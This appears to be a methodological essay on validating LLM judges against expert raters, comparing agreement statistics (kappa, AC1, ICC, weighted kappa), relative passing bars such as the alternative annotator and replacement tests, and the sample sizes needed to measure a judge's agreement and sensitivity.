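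A low kappa on a rare kind of violation may reflect its rarity, but it may also mean that the judge is missing the violations. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to rarity. But kappa is also −0.01 when the humans mark one item in 100 as a violation and the judge marks a different one. They agree on 98 percent of the items, even though the judge missed the only violation. With so few violations, nobody knows yet whether the judge can detect them.

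No single statistic is enough. Percent agreement and AC1 don't distinguish Judge X from Judge Y, kappa and macro-F1 don't distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one, and sensitivity and specificity don't show how common faults are. A study can easily address this by reporting the four counts behind the statistics (86, 4, 6 and 4 for Judge X), which let readers compute any of them. The evaluator should also give a confidence interval for each statistic. Even if all of them are high, significance tests on the judge's labels may be unreliable, because the remaining errors can still favour one system.

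### Grades and scores

Many judges give a grade instead of a yes or no, so the size of an error also matters. For example, a judge might grade each of five answers exactly one point higher than the experts do.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' grade | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge's grade | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

**Rank correlation** (Spearman's ρ) measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order. Without tied grades,

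ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks and *n* the number of answers. Every *d* is 0 here, so ρ is a perfect 1, although every grade is wrong. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points lie on a straight line, is also 1. If the pass mark is 5, the judge passes an answer that the experts failed.

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses. Let *o* be the observed share of each combination of grades, *e* the share expected by chance, and *w* a penalty that grows with the distance between the two grades:

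κ*w* = 1 − Σ*wo* / Σ*we*.

Quadratic weights set *w* to the squared distance, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. The shifted judge has a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.80. Its ordinary kappa, which counts all disagreements equally, is −0.19.

The choice of weights makes a large difference on real data as well. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed an older study in which two neurologists sorted 69 New Orleans patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 33 patients, but when they disagreed they were usually one class apart. Ordinary kappa is 0.30, and kappa with quadratic weights is 0.63. A weighted kappa is therefore only comparable with others that use the same weights. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws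 in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows this rule for its ordered score of a proposed law's structure, comparing the judge's quadratic kappa with the same statistic for each of the ten pairs among its five experts. Weighted kappa does not distinguish many small errors from a few large ones, since both can give the same value.

The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

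ICC = (variance between answers) / (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance).

For the shifted judge that is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.83. Some versions of the ICC leave out the variance between raters and would give a perfect 1, so a study has to name the version it used. The ICC also depends on how widely the answers differ. If the experts' grades were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and the judge again added a point to each, the ICC would rise to 0.95, even though the judge's errors would be the same size.

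Nagl and colleagues combine several statistics for their German law exams because each detects a failure that the others miss. They report correlations to check the ordering of answers, the average distance in points to detect constant strictness or leniency, and kappa to check the pass-or-fail decision. They use the ICC only for the human graders, to measure the reliability of a single grader and of the graders' average.

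| Statistic | Labels it suits | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any | Ignoring a rare label |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes or no | A flood of false alarms when faults are rare |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered, two raters | Whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, several raters | One bad rater in a group that otherwise agrees |
| Macro-F1 | Unordered | Whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
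| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered | Ignoring a rare label |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades | A few large errors among many exact matches |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Sizeable errors when the answers differ widely |
| Rank correlation | Ordered grades or scores | A constant shift |

### Why pooling criteria hides failures

Some criteria in a rubric are nearly always met and others hardly ever. A judge can therefore score well on a single kappa pooled across all criteria just by reproducing that pattern.

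Pooling criteria can produce a high kappa even when a judge agrees with experts no better than chance on each criterion. Suppose experts grade 100 legal memos on two criteria and find that 95 name the correct court and 5 mention an obscure exception. A judge that marks the court as correct and the exception as missing in every memo matches the experts on 190 of the 200 decisions. Across both criteria, the experts and the judge each mark half the decisions as met, so chance agreement is 50 percent and the pooled kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.90. On each criterion separately, kappa is 0. Pooled sensitivity and specificity are just as misleading, at 95 percent each.

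An overall kappa can hide much weaker agreement on some criteria, so someone who sees only that figure may trust the judges on criteria where they often disagree with humans. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three LLM judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" down to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

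A long rubric may leave too few examples of each criterion to report agreement separately for each one. The evaluator can then group criteria that are of the same kind and occur with similar frequency, while still reporting separately any criterion that concerns patient safety or a client's legal rights.

### The comparison of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues show at scale how much the choice of statistic can matter. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three public benchmarks of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 labelled by correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 in which one answer is agreed to be better.

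On MT-Bench, the judges' percent agreement (exact match with the human labels) ranged from 79 to 85 percent, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the two measures was 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and conclude that a judge with 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of that gap. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), and the paper puts chance agreement at about one third. Agreement of 85 percent would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the drop occurs because the exact-match figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa includes them.

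A kappa of 0.48 with chance agreement of one third means the judge agreed with the humans on about 65 percent of all comparisons, ties included. The original MT-Bench paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported very similar agreement between GPT-4 and humans, at 85 percent without ties and 66 percent with them. So of the 37 points between 85 percent and 0.48, about 20 come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. The average gap over all 21 judges also splits roughly in half, although the exact shares depend on how often each judge calls a tie. On the comparisons without ties, where chance agreement is one half, 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

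Leaving out ties isn't necessarily the better choice. LLM judges tend not to call them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25 percent of comparisons and had trouble recognising the pairs that people considered equal. A hospital that wants to know whether a cheap model's summaries are as good as an expensive one's needs a judge that can recognise a tie. Including or excluding ties can be right for a given use, but exact match and kappa should be calculated on the same items.

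The other benchmarks fit this explanation. RewardBench has no ties, and its average gap was only about 10 points. When two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so the gap between them equals the judge's error rate. The judges averaged 91 percent agreement on RewardBench, which implies a gap of 9 points. On JudgeBench, the gap ranged from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B. This contradicts the paper's statement that the size of the overstatement depends on the benchmark, not the judge.

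Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, by 15 places (14 in the paper's abstract). A judge's place on MT-Bench means little, because neighbouring judges were less than 0.01 apart on average. But the differences between the benchmarks are real, and agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench didn't predict whether a judge could recognise a correct answer on JudgeBench. Llama and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.47 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench Llama had 0.28 and Kimi 0.72.

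Repeatability did not predict position bias either. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly while favouring one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest score of 0.988, yet the answer in one position won about 62 percent of its comparisons. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias. A low position bias can be misleading too. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 14 percent of pairs when the two answers swapped places, but it favoured neither position overall because its errors went both ways and cancelled out.

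From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a minimum validation protocol with five requirements:

1. Report kappa or alpha beside exact match, and treat it as the main result.
2. Present every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times, with randomness turned down and stored replies switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness.
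5. If the test–retest score is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol costs little to run because it uses only public data, and it would catch a bad judge like Qwen 3 8B. It is better suited to rejecting bad judges than to approving good ones. None of its steps involves a doctor or a lawyer, and it doesn't require sensitivity and specificity. With a position bias just under 0.10, one position would still win almost 60 percent of the time. The study also suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models may judge better in normal use.

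### The verbal bands

Many papers describe kappa in words, usually on the scale of Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of US court decisions with sentences labelled by an LLM, reports a kappa of 0.85 in a human check of those labels. It calls this almost perfect and treats it as validating the labelling.

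Landis and Koch called the divisions in their kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the multiple sclerosis diagnoses. Even in that example, the label depends on the choice of weights. Agreement on the New Orleans patients is "fair" with unweighted kappa and "substantial" with quadratic weights.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Two raters who are each right 85 percent of the time, with independent errors and equally common labels, reach a kappa of 0.49 with two labels and 0.66 with five. Their agreement rises from "moderate" to "substantial" even though they are no more accurate. The cutoffs for these terms also vary between scales. Wongpakaran and colleagues compare three scales, and Judge X's 0.39 is "fair" on two of them and "poor" on the third.

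Applying these labels to a different statistic makes the problem worse. Judge X's AC1 of 0.88 would count as "almost perfect", but so would Judge Y's 0.89, even though Judge Y marks everything as met. Vach and Gerke therefore reject using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Judge X misses six of every ten faults, so it can't clear discharge summaries on its own, even if it could rank two systems correctly.

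## Setting the bar: when a judge may stand in for an expert

A judge whose kappa with experts is 0.58 may be a good or poor substitute for an expert, depending partly on how well the experts agree with each other. Some evaluators ignore this and require a fixed value. Others set the bar relative to the expert baseline, which is how well the experts agree with each other on the same items, measured with the same statistic.

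### A fixed cut-off

One common bar is a kappa above 0.6, about where Landis and Koch's "substantial" band begins. Its main advantage is that careless experts can't lower it. But Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no universal standard for how high such a score must be.

The same cut-off can be too strict with some experts and too lenient with others. Suppose a criterion is met half the time, each expert is right with probability *a*, the judge is right with probability *b*, and all errors are independent. Then

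κ(expert, expert) = (2*a* − 1)² and κ(judge, expert) = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

If experts are each right 80 percent of the time, the kappa between any two of them is 0.36. A flawless judge would reach only 0.60 with any one of them, so it would not clear the bar. If the experts are right 95 percent of the time, a judge that is right only 84 percent of the time clears it, even though it makes about three times as many mistakes as they do.

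### Matching the experts' own agreement

The simplest relative bar is that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The medical benchmarks HealthBench and MedHELM both make this comparison. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an LLM judge of machine-written literature surveys had a kappa of 0.65 with human experts, which "approaches" the 0.70 between the experts. Whether a gap of 0.05 is small enough depends on how large a gap the evaluator can accept and how precisely the sample measures it.

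The two figures also have to be comparable. Suppose again that each expert is right 90 percent of the time and that errors are independent. Two experts then agree on 82 percent of items. A judge that is right only 84 percent of the time also agrees with the majority of three experts on 82 percent, because the majority label is wrong less often than a single expert's. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that the judge is as good as an expert. Evaluators should measure the judge's agreement with individual experts, or measure both the judge and each expert against the remaining experts.

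Some evaluators accept any judge whose agreement falls within the experts' own range. This range widens as the experts become less consistent. In the cardiovascular study, where the clinicians' agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, a judge at 0.20 would have passed.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a standard deviation instead of the full range. They tested 54 LLMs on 1,994 answers to general, technical and corporate questions. Three annotators had scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges reached it. The second step converts the judge's average kappa with the three annotators into a z-score:

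*z* = (κ(judge) − μ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of annotators. A judge with *z* between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent, and the paper places all 27 in its top tier.

The published numbers don't quite fit the stated rule. The paper gives the human mean as 0.801, but its z-scores fit a mean of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.024. With a mean of 0.801 and the same standard deviation, the bar would be about 0.777, and at least seven of the passing judges would fall below it. The paper also says that the human average depends on which judge is in the group, but its formula uses only pairs of humans, so the average shouldn't change.

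A more serious problem is that σ comes from only three numbers and measures how much the pairs of annotators differ. If the pairs' kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge at 0.79 fails with a z-score of −1.2. But if one annotator often disagrees with the other two and the kappas are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.50, a judge at 0.46 counts as human-like. Labelling more items wouldn't fix this, because σ reflects differences between people, not uncertainty from a small sample.

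### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a judge's kappa with experts is 0.58 and the experts' kappa with each other is 0.65. The difference is −0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.08. These data are compatible with the judge being much worse than the experts, with a kappa 0.22 lower. Yet an evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference, because the interval includes zero.

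A significance test assumes there is no difference and measures the evidence against that assumption. With few items, the confidence interval is wide and such evidence is hard to find. An evaluator who wanted to report "no significant difference" could therefore improve the odds by having experts label fewer items.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the judge. The evaluator decides in advance how much loss is acceptable, and the judge passes only if the whole interval lies above that limit. If the permitted loss is 0.10, the lower end of the interval must be above −0.10. Here the lower end is −0.22, so the judge has not passed. But the data don't show that the judge is worse than permitted, since much of the interval lies above −0.10.

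| Interval for judge minus experts | Significant difference? | Loss within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22 to +0.08 | No | Not shown |
| −0.06 to +0.04 | No | Yes |
| −0.09 to −0.03 | Yes, the judge is worse | Yes |
| −0.25 to −0.12 | Yes, the judge is worse | No |

The third row shows that a judge can be worse than the experts by a small but statistically significant margin and still be good enough.

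More items might settle the first case, but it would take about 25 times as many. If the estimate stayed at −0.07, the interval would have to extend no more than 0.03 below it, instead of 0.15, and an interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items.

The interval has to be for the difference between the two kappas, because hard items tend to lower both at once and separate intervals would be misleading. A common method is the paired bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws a new sample of items from the original one, with repeats allowed, computes both kappas on it and subtracts one from the other. Doing this several hundred times shows how much the difference varies.

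The permitted loss should depend on how the scores will be used. For a judge that clears discharge summaries, it would be more useful to limit the loss of sensitivity to serious errors than the loss of kappa.

### Replacing one expert on the panel

Another approach is to replace members of an expert panel with the judge, one at a time, and see whether the panel's agreement changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) does this with an LLM and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after each replacement, using a paired bootstrap. It then tests for equivalence, where a small p-value is evidence that alpha neither falls nor rises by more than a set margin. An LLM passed on film ratings (p = 0.004), but equivalence was not shown on fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155).

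An equivalence test will not pass a judge that clearly raises the panel's agreement, even if the judge is more accurate than the people. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore use a non-inferiority test. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the judge's, and check whether alpha falls by more than a margin. For a panel of three, the default margin is

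ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*),

where *R* is the human panel's alpha. The judge may thus increase the panel's disagreement by at most a tenth.

This is stricter than a permitted loss of 0.10, because with a human alpha of 0.65 the margin is 0.035. A mixed panel of two humans and the judge has three pairs, two of which include the judge. If the judge's agreement with the humans is 0.58, the panel's alpha is roughly (0.65 + 0.58 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.60. The drop of about 0.047 exceeds the margin, so this judge would fail however many items the experts labelled, unless the estimates changed.

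Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of LLM and dataset passed the test. One image dataset has known correct labels, so the test's results can be checked against each model's actual accuracy. Human annotators were right 94 percent of the time on that dataset. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test, though labels for everyday images are much easier to score than a legal memo.

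### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues compare the judge with one expert at a time, checking which of the two better matches the remaining experts. Their method needs at least three experts and, for its standard significance test, at least 30 items, though they advise 50 to 100. With fewer than 30, the evaluator should use a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution, but they strongly recommend labelling more items instead.

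Suppose three physicians and an LLM judge each mark 100 criteria as met or not met. The physicians all agree on 70 criteria, and the judge contradicts them on 18 of those. On the other 30, one physician disagrees with the other two. The judge sides with the majority on 27 of these and with the lone physician on 3.

1. Leave out physician A. For each criterion, find the share of the remaining physicians whose label A matches, and the share whose label the judge matches.
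2. Count how often each does at least as well as the other. The judge does so on 82 criteria and A on 88, since the 70 ties count for both. A therefore leads by *d* = 0.06.
3. Apply an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. The judge beats A if the data show that A's true lead is smaller than ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is *t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and *n* the number of items. Here it is (0.06 − 0.20) / 0.055 = −2.6, which gives a p-value of 0.006.
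4. Repeat this for B and C, then correct for having run several tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false wins to 5 percent. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027.
5. Compute the winning rate, which is the share of experts the judge beats. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

| Physician left out | Judge closer to the rest | Physician closer | Tie | Physician's lead | p-value | Judge wins? |
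|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 70 | 0.06 | 0.006 | Yes |
| B | 11 | 18 | 71 | 0.07 | 0.009 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 18 | 78 | 0.14 | 0.09 | No |

The judge passes with a winning rate of 0.67, even though every physician matched the other physicians better than the judge did. On average, the physicians agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the judge. The judge also contradicted a unanimous panel on 18 of the 100 criteria. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge would have beaten none of the physicians.

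The choice of allowance also strongly affects whether a judge passes. On the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, almost every LLM passed with an allowance above 0.3 and almost none with one below 0.05. They recommend their largest value, 0.2, for experts because experts are expensive and their reliability makes them hard to match. But mistakes in medicine and law can have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes, and a hospital would have good reason to choose one well below 0.2.

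Because the basic test uses raw agreement, it can also approve a judge that never finds a fault. Judge Y from the previous section marked every criterion as met. If three experts unanimously marked 10 of 100 criteria as not met, each would lead Judge Y by only 0.10, so with an allowance of 0.2, Judge Y would beat all three. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of whether summaries were factually consistent, where human annotators gave the top score 89 percent of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 was the only model that gave the top score about as often. It passed the test for factual consistency, although its correlation with people across all the summary ratings was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight. Judge Y would fail the replacement tests here because they use Krippendorff's alpha.

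As with kappa, each kind of criterion needs its own test. On images of skin lesions, all the LLMs passed the test for colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority's label. In the Thai bar exam, such a judge would never side with Examiner A. One remedy is to require the judge to pass within each group of experts. Omar and colleagues tried this on chatbot safety ratings from annotators in 13 demographic groups. Four LLMs passed against the whole pool, but only one passed in every group.

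### When the experts agree poorly

All relative bars get lower when experts agree less. The table shows the lowest judge–expert kappa that could pass with a very large sample, assuming three equally accurate experts and evenly split yes-or-no labels.

| Bar | Experts' kappa is 0.80 | Experts' kappa is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Permitted loss of 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Replacement test of Omar and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.08 |
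| Alternative annotator test, allowance 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Alternative annotator test, allowance 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Experts with a kappa of 0.20 agree on 60 percent of these items. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with them on 50 percent, and the alternative annotator test would pass it with an allowance of 0.2. The fixed cut-off would fail even a flawless judge, whose kappa with such experts would be only 0.45.

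In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, Calderon and colleagues said that an LLM was unlikely to pass against noisy annotators, because noise makes it harder to establish who is better. In the later version, which adds simulations, they concede that an LLM might pass against weak annotators. They tell researchers to report how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and label more items.

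Such a pass is hard to interpret. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of how language models represent information, three people and an LLM labeled 58 items. The people's average kappa with each other was only 0.29, while the LLM's average with them was 0.44, and the LLM beat all three. If the labels were evenly split between yes and no and all errors were independent, these figures would mean that the people were right about 77 percent of the time and the LLM about 91 percent. But the LLM could also have reached 0.44 by sharing some of the people's mistakes, and the agreement figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

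A judge can still fail when expert agreement is low. In one dataset on persuasiveness, the human alpha was 0.31, and substituting any of the 11 LLMs tested lowered it to 0.18 or less, so all of them failed. The risk of passing a bad judge is greatest when agreement is close to chance. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

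One response is to require the judge to be only as consistent as experts are with each other. Demanding more seems unfair if a hospital would otherwise ask one clinician to grade each answer. Calderon and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that an LLM should pass if it is more reliable than the available annotators. Some disagreements between experts may also be legitimate.

This argument is weaker when one LLM judge replaces many people. If 50 clinicians each grade 20 answers, one clinician's strictness affects only those 20, and some of the individual biases cancel out in the average. If a single judge grades all 1,000 answers, its bias affects every score. A judge can therefore grade individual answers at least as accurately as a typical clinician and still give a worse estimate of the system's overall quality.

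The other response is to repair the rubric and the reference before testing the judge. Poor agreement often comes from an unclear criterion, as with the missing citation in the Thai exam. Once the rubric covers such cases, the experts should agree more, which raises the bar for the judge. These repairs take expert time, and they can't remove disagreements among experts who all understand the criterion.

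For medicine and law, the better default is to try to improve low expert agreement before testing a judge against it, because the disagreement may come from fixable confusion, and passing against a low baseline shows very little about the judge. If experts still differ on a criterion after a pilot and a clearer rubric, the evaluator can accept their agreement as the ceiling and report it beside the judge's result. Omar and colleagues advise against running their test if human agreement is below 0.2. That threshold rules out random judges, but it is low for a criterion that concerns patient safety. For such criteria, the evaluator can also require a fixed minimum sensitivity, measured on outputs with deliberately planted errors.

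## How many items experts must label

To show that a judge meets a required level of agreement with experts, a study needs a sample large enough to measure that agreement precisely. Kim observes that studies don't usually justify the size of their validation samples. A short calculation gives the required size, which is often several times larger than the 30 to 200 labels that most guides suggest.

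### The interval around kappa

If experts labelled a different sample of outputs, the judge's kappa would come out slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. The observed agreement *a* is a proportion, so its standard error on *n* items is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Kappa is (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). With the chance agreement *e* fixed, any change in *a* changes kappa by 1/(1 − *e*) times as much, so

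SE(κ) ≈ √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) / (1 − *e*).

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a test of software that classifies dental scans, used this formula to check whether 59 patients were enough. For one measure with an expected kappa of 0.35, the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.54. The paper describes this as adequate for an exploratory study.

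Suppose a judge and an expert agree on 80 percent of yes-or-no labels that are evenly split. Chance agreement is then 0.5, kappa is 0.6, and its standard error is 0.8/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items both have labeled.

| Items | 95% interval | If the measured kappa is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.29 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| 50 | ±0.22 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | ±0.16 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | ±0.11 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
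| 500 | ±0.07 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many items. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives an example in which an interval of ±0.05 around a kappa of 0.70 requires 784 items. The formula above gives the same number.

Kappa is less precise when labels are skewed. In the earlier example, the judge was right on 90 percent of both met and unmet criteria, and its kappa was 0.59 when 90 percent of the criteria were met. That kappa is almost the same as the one in the table, but a fuller formula, which allows for the uncertainty in *e*, gives an interval of ±0.16 with 200 items instead of ±0.11. The evaluator would need about twice as many items to narrow the interval to ±0.11.

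Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that common statistical packages compute the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make this interval too narrow. With the skewed labels above, for example, 200 items would appear to give ±0.13. The interval is instead too wide when labels are evenly split, and 50 items would appear to give ±0.28.

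All these formulas are unreliable for very small samples. Vanbelle and colleagues put the limit at about 30 items for two raters and advise caution when agreement is above 0.90. In their example, two obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart rate recordings and agreed on 17. Kappa was 0.69, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00.

Resampling the items with a bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeatedly drew 20 support tickets from a set of 120 and compared the accuracy of eight prompts. The 95 percent intervals from the simplest bootstrap contained the true difference in accuracy on only 88 percent of draws, and those from a more elaborate version on only 82 percent. The study compared accuracy, not kappa, but its results are a reason to distrust any bootstrap on 20 items.

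Numerical grades need fewer items than yes-or-no labels. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* covers Bonett's formula, which gives an interval for the intraclass correlation (ICC) of roughly ±1.96(1 − ICC²)/√*n* when one judge and one expert grade *n* items. At an ICC of 0.70, an interval of ±0.05 requires 401 items, about half as many as for a kappa of 0.70. An evaluator who converts grades to passes and fails before comparing them therefore loses useful information. Weighted kappa on ordered grades rarely has a simple formula, according to *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, so the evaluator has to simulate data instead.

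### What the usual advice buys

The lowest recommendations are around 30 items. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples and then testing the finished judge on 15 to 20 new ones. With 50 labels, a measured kappa of 0.60 could mean a true kappa anywhere from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Fifty labels are enough to reject a judge that does no better than chance, but not to choose between two decent ones. The final test is less precise, even with 20 samples. A judge with a true kappa of 0.6 would score 0.8 or higher on it about one time in five, so a good result doesn't prove that the judge will do as well on new data.

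Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each system or condition being compared, and accepts no fewer than 15. But those labels are used to correct the judge's scores, which is a separate calculation from measuring its agreement with experts.

The alternative annotator test can manage with 50 to 100 items partly because it allows the judge a generous margin. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each way the system can fail, so a judge that checks five kinds of failure would need 500 to 1,000 labels in total. At 200 examples, the interval of ±0.11 can separate a mediocre judge from a very good one.

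Andersson's blog post *Your LLM-as-judge eval set is too small. Here is the math* also recommends starting with 200 labels, on the grounds that this gives a confidence interval no wider than 0.10 at a kappa of 0.6. The interval is actually about 0.22 wide, and narrowing it to 0.10 would take nearly 1,000 labels. The post's figure is roughly right if 0.10 means half the interval's width.

Showing that a judge's kappa exceeds a required minimum is harder than estimating the kappa. Suppose the minimum is 0.60 and the judge's true kappa is 0.70. Monti and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 503 items for an 80 percent chance of showing that the judge exceeds the minimum. With 200 items, the chance is only about 40 percent. If the true kappa were 0.80, about 126 items would be enough for an 80 percent chance. A small sample can therefore be adequate for an excellent judge, but the evaluator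 doesn't know in advance whether the judge is excellent.

### Why rare errors set the size

Far larger samples are necessary when the judge's job is to catch rare errors. If an error counts as the positive label, sensitivity is the share of true errors that the judge catches, and only outputs that contain an error provide any information about it. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 10 points, the experts must find

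1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 35 true errors.

Monti and colleagues divide this number by the share of outputs that contain an error to get the size of a random sample. If that share is 6 percent, the sample needs nearly 600 outputs.

| Outputs with an error | Random items for ±10 points | Random items for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 277 |
| 20% | 173 | 692 |
| 6% | 577 | 2,305 |
| 1% | 3,458 | 13,830 |

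If a physician needs ten minutes to score a summary, as in the study that Genovese and colleagues describe, 577 summaries take 96 hours. Those summaries would contain 35 errors on average, so the evaluator would need about 710 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least 35. The confidence interval is also lopsided when sensitivity is this close to 100 percent. If the judge caught 32 of 35 errors, or 91 percent, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent.

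In another post, *Calibration set size for LLM-as-judge*, Andersson says that 50 labels are too few if, for example, 6 percent of outputs contain a safety violation. Fifty random outputs would contain three violations on average, and about one such sample in 20 would contain none. If the judge caught two of three, its sensitivity could be anything from about 21 to 94 percent. Even 200 labels would yield only 12 violations, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about 17 points.

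A sample of 200 expert-labeled items may be enough to estimate overall kappa quite precisely but still leave the evaluator with almost no idea whether the judge catches dosing errors or missed limitation periods.

### Enriched samples and reweighting

An enriched sample contains a larger share of faulty outputs than occurs in practice. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for AI agents, recommends about 50 passes and 50 fails even when most real outputs are good. It reserves 40 to 45 percent of these for the final test, which therefore contains about 20 faulty outputs. The guide's target before that test is for the judge to label more than 90 percent of passes and more than 90 percent of fails correctly. Even if the judge then catches 19 of 20 faulty outputs in the final test, its true sensitivity could be as low as 76 percent.

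A balanced sample also raises kappa, because kappa depends on how common each label is. To estimate kappa for normal use, the evaluator can weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an output with a one in 40 chance of being sampled counts as 40 outputs. Kim traces this method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

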